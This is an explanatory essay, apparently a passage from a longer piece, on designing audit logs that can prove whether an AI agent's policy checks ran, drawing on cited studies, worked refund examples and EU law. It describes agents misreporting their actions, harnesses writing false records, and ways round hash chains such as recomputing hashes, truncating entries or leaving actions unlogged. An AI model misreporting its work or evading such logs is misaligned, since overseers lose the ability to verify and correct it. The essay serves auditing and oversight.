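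Nian and colleagues turn this into a proposition. Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields that a rule $\pi$ requires, and let $\widehat{F}_\pi(\mathcal{L})$ be all the fields that the log $\mathcal{L}$ holds about the steps relevant to that rule. Then:

$$F_\pi\not\subseteq\widehat{F}_\pi(\mathcal{L})\;\Rightarrow\;\pi(\mathcal{L})=\bot$$

The symbol $\bot$ means "undecidable". If a required field is missing from every relevant entry, nobody can decide the rule from that log. The proposition follows almost directly from the definition of "required", and the team concedes that it isn't deep. It still matters in practice because one missing field affects every rule that needs it, however many events the log holds.

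Suppose the online shop's refund log has four fields: order, amount, time and status. The shop has five rules.

| Rule | Required field missing from the log | Can an auditor decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above $2,000 | none | yes |
| No more than one refund per order | none | yes |
| A person approves every refund above $500 | approval | no |
| The approval is less than 24 hours old | time of approval | no |
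| The approver did not take the original order | approver | no |

An auditor can use the log to tell whether two of the five rules were followed. In a year, the log would gain 730,000 entries, including about 73,000 refunds above $500, and the auditor couldn't tell whether a person had approved any of those refunds. If the shop adds an approval field today, the auditor can check the approval rule for new refunds but not for old ones.

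The proposition is about a rule as a whole, but single refunds can be easier to judge. A $40 refund complies with the approval rule whether or not the log has an approval field, because the rule doesn't apply to it. The shop can also rerun its automated policy check on an old refund to see whether it was valid. That may be enough if the shop wants its money back, but it doesn't show whether the check ran at the time.

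### When a missing entry proves a missing check

An empty approval field doesn't prove that the approval check did not run, because the software may have failed to save an approval. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their measure of lifecycle coverage, which can't distinguish a phase that did not occur from one that occurred without a record. They suggest that logs may need explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, but leave the problem open.

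*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping group, gives a condition under which a missing entry is proof. Its invented example is a firm whose agent emails documents. The firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment before the agent sends anything outside the firm. The agent keeps one log, an authorization server keeps a second that records approvals, and a mail gateway keeps a third that records deliveries.

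| Email | What the logs contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | all three logs agree, and the server has an earlier approval | complied |
| tx-23 | the gateway delivered it; the agent's log has only a click in its chat window; the server's log is complete and has no approval | violated |
| tx-31 | no log has an approval, but the server lost its log for that hour | undecidable |
| an extra email from the agent's account | the gateway delivered it; the agent's log has no entry; a person could have used the same account | undecidable |

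A search for approvals would find none for either tx-23 or tx-31. The verdicts differ because the server's log is complete for tx-23, so it would contain any approval. An approval for tx-31 could have been in the hour of log that the server lost. Zhao recommends reporting the lost log as a separate fault, but not as a policy violation.

A missing approval proves a violation if other records show that the action happened and the approval log is complete for the relevant period. The shop has a 24-hour limit on approvals, so for the $640 refund, the log must be complete for the 24 hours before the payment. The proof also assumes that the independent logs are accurate and that neither the agent nor the team running it can change them.

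Proving that every check ran is much harder than proving that one did not. If a shop claims that a person approves all 200 of its large refunds each day, one unapproved large refund would disprove the claim. To support it, the shop needs an approval for each of the 200 and evidence that it made no other large refunds that day.

### Numbered entries before and after the check

Numbering the entries in a log helps to show that it is complete. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes recorders outside the agents' control at five points, including tool calls and messages between agents. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a lost entry leaves a gap that can raise an alarm as soon as the next one arrives. Before the system starts, the operator also signs a list of the channels that the recorders cover and the known channels that they don't. An investigator can then tell a record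 that went missing from one that nobody had arranged to keep. The design has no test results yet.

Numbering alone doesn't expose a gate that never starts, because such a gate takes no number and leaves no gap. The log also needs an entry showing that a check was due. The shop could combine the two like this:

1. Before starting the policy check, the harness writes an opening entry with a request number, the order, the amount and the gates that must run.
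2. As soon as the gate starts, it takes the next number from its own counter, which it saves so that a crash can't reset it. When the gate finishes, it writes its decision under both numbers.
3. The executor looks up the decision. After sending the refund, it writes a closing entry under the request number.

| Opening entry | Gate's decision | Closing entry | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4417 | passed | sent | the check ran and the refund went out |
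| 4418 | blocked | none | the check stopped the refund |
| 4419 | none, and the gate's own numbers have no gap | sent | the check never started |
| 4420 | none, and the gate's own numbers have a gap | sent | the gate started, then crashed or lost its decision |
| 4421 | passed, but later than the closing entry | sent | the check finished too late |
| 4422 | passed | none | the executor failed, or it paid and lost its entry |
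| 4423 | none | none | the request stopped before a decision, or both entries are missing |
| none | none | sent | the refund bypassed the opening step |

Request 4419 is the silent skip, and the shop can prove it. The opening entry shows a check was due, the closing entry shows the refund went out, and the gate's unbroken numbers rule out a check that started but lost its result. For request 4420, the shop knows something went wrong but not whether the gate reached a decision. If several requests lack a decision at about the same time, the shop may not be able to match each gap in the gate's numbers to its request.

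The list of required gates in the opening entry should come from the shop's policy, not from the gates the harness loaded. If a harness dropped a malformed hook, as GitHub's Copilot agent does, and built its list from the rest, the opening entry would not list the dropped check as required, and the skip would look like normal operation.

The action can also depend on the record, as in the Agent Control Protocol. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a broker that controls what coding agents may do. The broker has to write a numbered authorization record before each operation can run, and it writes a final record afterwards. If it can't write the final record, it reports an audit failure, but the operation has already taken effect. For the shop, that would look like request 4422, and only the payment processor's ledger could show whether the customer got the money.

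Even this design can lose entries in a crash. The broker can force each record onto the disk before continuing, but this option was off when the team measured the system's speed. An operator who needs the log to prove that a check did not run should probably turn it on and accept the delay, since a log that may have lost its last few entries isn't complete for that period.

### Edits, deletions and entries that nobody wrote

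The shop's proof for request 4419 fails if someone could have deleted the gate's decision afterwards and renumbered the rest. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple one. The software computes a hash of each entry together with the hash of the entry before it:

$$h_i=H(e_i\,\|\,h_{i-1})$$

Here $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$, $h_i$ is its hash, $H$ is the hash function, and the double bar means joining the two pieces of text. If someone changes $640 to $64 in entry 1,200, the hash of that entry no longer matches. Deleting the entry breaks the link to entry 1,201. A short program can recompute the chain from the beginning and report the first mismatch.

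The chain has two weaknesses, which *BioFirewall* (2026) explains for its own log. Someone with full control of the log can change an entry and recompute every later hash. They can also delete entries from the end without breaking the chain, because the first 1,900 entries of a valid chain of 2,000 are themselves a valid chain. To catch either change, another party has to hold the latest hash and the number of entries. The shop's harness could send both to the finance team every hour.

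Digital signatures add protection against outsiders, because only someone with the gate's private key can sign a new entry. Nian and colleagues rank logs on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. They warn that signing an old log proves only that nobody has changed it since it was signed. If a log was open to edits in March and signed in April, it is weak evidence of what happened in March.

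None of this exposes an event that nobody recorded. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a recorder that used hash chains and regularly published a summary hash. In tests on synthetic agent activity, it detected every edit, deletion and reordering. But they state that completeness is not a design goal, since the recorder can protect only the events that reach it.

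Zhao proves that this limit applies to any such log. Suppose an agent sends two approved emails and logs both. If it also sends an unapproved email without logging it, the log is identical, with the same hashes and signatures. No rule that uses only the agent's log can therefore determine whether the unapproved email was sent.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a real coding-agent harness, and made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence that the model never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

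### A second writer

Because a model can misreport what it did, Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write each entry as it happens and append it to a store that the agent can't change. The agent's ordinary files and session history are unsuitable because the agent can edit the files and an undo can remove part of the history. Their design still relies on the harness being trustworthy, and it doesn't protect against an operator who can rewrite the store.

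That trust isn't always safe. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the record. They also found that SWE-agent, a research harness for coding agents, lost entries without any interference. When the model makes several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5, 19 of 28 runs had records with missing tool calls. Overall, 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

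Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second record. In a test that altered one item in each of 115 records, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Human annotators, judging by majority, flagged 37% and 10%, respectively.

A separate ledger worked much better. The team's test environment kept one outside the harness, recording the traffic between harness and model and the programs that ran. By checking the ledger and the harness's record against each other, the team found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. They had fixed the comparison rules before these records existed, which makes it less likely that they tuned the rules to fit.

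A ledger in that position could show that the harness had started a hook as a separate program, but not what a check inside the harness's own code had decided. To record that decision, the gate has to write and sign its own entry, as in the shop's three-entry design. The payment processor's ledger would then cover refunds for which the harness never wrote an opening entry.

### A test on 240 agent runs

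Shah and Kathrotia tested how much the content of a record matters. Their harness writes an entry whenever information moves, such as when the agent reads something, takes an action, saves a memory or hands work to another agent, or when the harness compacts the context or undoes earlier steps. Each entry includes the source of the information, the approval behind an action, how many times the agent has used that approval, and the checks that ran.

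The researchers ran 240 multi-step tasks and injected faults into half of them, with 20 runs for each of six kinds of fault. In one kind, compaction dropped a user's constraint. In another, the agent reused an old approval after the harness had undone the original action. They then tried to find the faults using four versions of the record. One followed OpenTelemetry, a common standard for software traces, and another held only tool calls.

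| Record | Faulty runs found | Good runs flagged | Faulty runs traced to the exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style trace | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Full record, simple checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full record, with a model for some checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The detector did badly with the OpenTelemetry-style trace, both missing failures and raising false alarms. The trace had no lasting record of approvals, so the detector flagged privileged actions in 42 good runs although the user had approved them. The simple checks on the full record compared hashes, labels and identifiers without calling a model. They missed only cases in which a summary kept every identifier but reworded a constraint so that its meaning was lost.

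The researchers also removed parts of the full record to find out which ones helped to locate a fault. For these faults, the links between each piece of information and its source mattered most. Without them, the researchers traced 48.3% of faulty runs to the right step. They traced 65.0% without the approval data and the identifiers that tie an undo to the model server's memory, and 83.3% without the comparison of text before and after a summary.

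Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the record, so the 98.3% is mainly evidence that the record has the fields these faults disturb. It isn't an estimate of how many faults the record would reveal in a company's daily work. There were no false alarms in the 120 good runs, but even if those runs were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%, or 50 false alarms in 2,000 daily refunds.

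The experiment's six kinds of fault did not include a gate that never ran. The full record lists the checks that ran and their results, so a skipped check would be missing from that list. The record can also list the agent's outstanding obligations, and a reader could spot a skipped check if it appeared there as required but had no result. The design could therefore help detect silent skips, but this experiment provides no evidence of how well it would work.

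### Storage and privacy

Records can be small and add little delay. Shah and Kathrotia's entries averaged 524 bytes, and most took 12 to 22 microseconds to write. Entries for compaction took about 82 microseconds because the software had to compare two versions of the text. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured records of 512 bytes and a delay of about 48 microseconds per event. Aegis, which also scans each call, added only about 8 milliseconds.

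The shop would write about 6,240 entries a day: 2,020 opening entries, 2,020 policy decisions, 200 approvals and 2,000 closing entries. At 524 bytes each, they would take up 3.3 megabytes a day, or 1.2 gigabytes a year. Storage would matter more to a very large operator. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a million runs a day, each with a thousand entries, would produce half a terabyte daily.

Full content, such as prompts, documents and screenshots, takes up most of the storage. The screenshots from a single run with a thousand entries can take up hundreds of megabytes or more. An operator who can't store everything can keep only a sample of the content but still keep every opening entry, decision and closing entry, so that a missing decision can't be a result of sampling.

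Dedicated fields also make the log easier to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched their synthetic logs for gate decisions, all the results of a structured query were relevant, compared with 1.3% of the results of a plain text search.

Privacy is a harder problem, because a detailed log of refunds contains customers' names, purchases and complaints, as well as the working hours of the employees who approve them. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full audit records can conflict with laws that require companies to keep as little personal data as possible, but don't offer a worked-out solution.

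The shop can reduce the conflict by separating the proof from the content. To prove that a check was missing, it needs request numbers, times, gate names and gate decisions, but not the customer's complaint. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing identifiers as keyed hashes, which are computed with a secret key. An ordinary hash would do little to protect an order number, since anyone could hash every possible number and compare the results with the stored hash.

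Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event's content with its own key and store that content separately from the hash chain. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't read the rest. This restriction holds only while the operator controls which keys it hands over. The software derives the individual keys from one key per batch, so if a court ordered the operator to hand over the batch key, every event in the batch would be readable. Because the content is stored separately, the shop could also delete a customer's details without breaking the chain, although whether the remaining hash still counts as personal data is a legal question.

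### What law and international guidance require

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires that people can oversee these systems, which includes understanding a system's limits, watching for their own tendency to trust it too much, and overriding or stopping it. According to Zhao, these duties apply from December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants normally would be.

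Suppose the applicant-screening agent must get a person's approval before it rejects anyone. Its log records every rejection automatically but has no approval field. On a plain reading, this log satisfies Article 12, because the rejections are events and the system records them. Zhao similarly points out that the article requires recording but doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. A regulator could still argue that a skipped approval is an event worth recording, because one purpose of the logs is to help identify risks. But that duty would depend on interpretation, since the article doesn't explicitly require a record of missing checks.

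Article 14 concerns whether a person is able to oversee the system, so it doesn't fill the gap. A system can have a working stop button and a trained overseer and still lose an approval request. Zhao points out that a log of clicks on "approve" doesn't prove oversight either, because it doesn't show what the person understood.

International guidance has a similar gap. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from AI developers, government institutes, universities and civil society agreed on research priorities for AI safety. A companion report on agents lists auditability among its ten principles, meaning that authorized parties should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. Under the report's guidance, developers should log inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected, and companies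 that deploy agents should protect the logs against tampering. The guidance isn't binding, and its advice on auditability doesn't mention checks that failed to run. Recording them seems necessary for auditability, because nobody can fully reconstruct the decision behind a $640 refund without knowing whether the check ran, was waived or never started.

More specific technical standards could close the gap, but at least one draft omits details an auditor would need. A September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, lists seven minimum fields for agents' audit logs. Zhao notes that the fields include the action an agent requested but not the action's arguments. A log with only those fields could show that the agent requested a refund but not the amount, so an auditor couldn't tell whether the $500 rule applied. Two formal standards on AI logging,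 one international and one European, were nearly complete in September, but Zhao did not have access to their texts.

For now, a company that wants a record of missing checks has to ask for one when it buys or builds an agent. Zhao advises buyers to ask who writes each record and which ones the agent doesn't write. The shop could also ask what the log shows if the policy check never starts, then test the vendor's answer by disabling the check for one planted refund.
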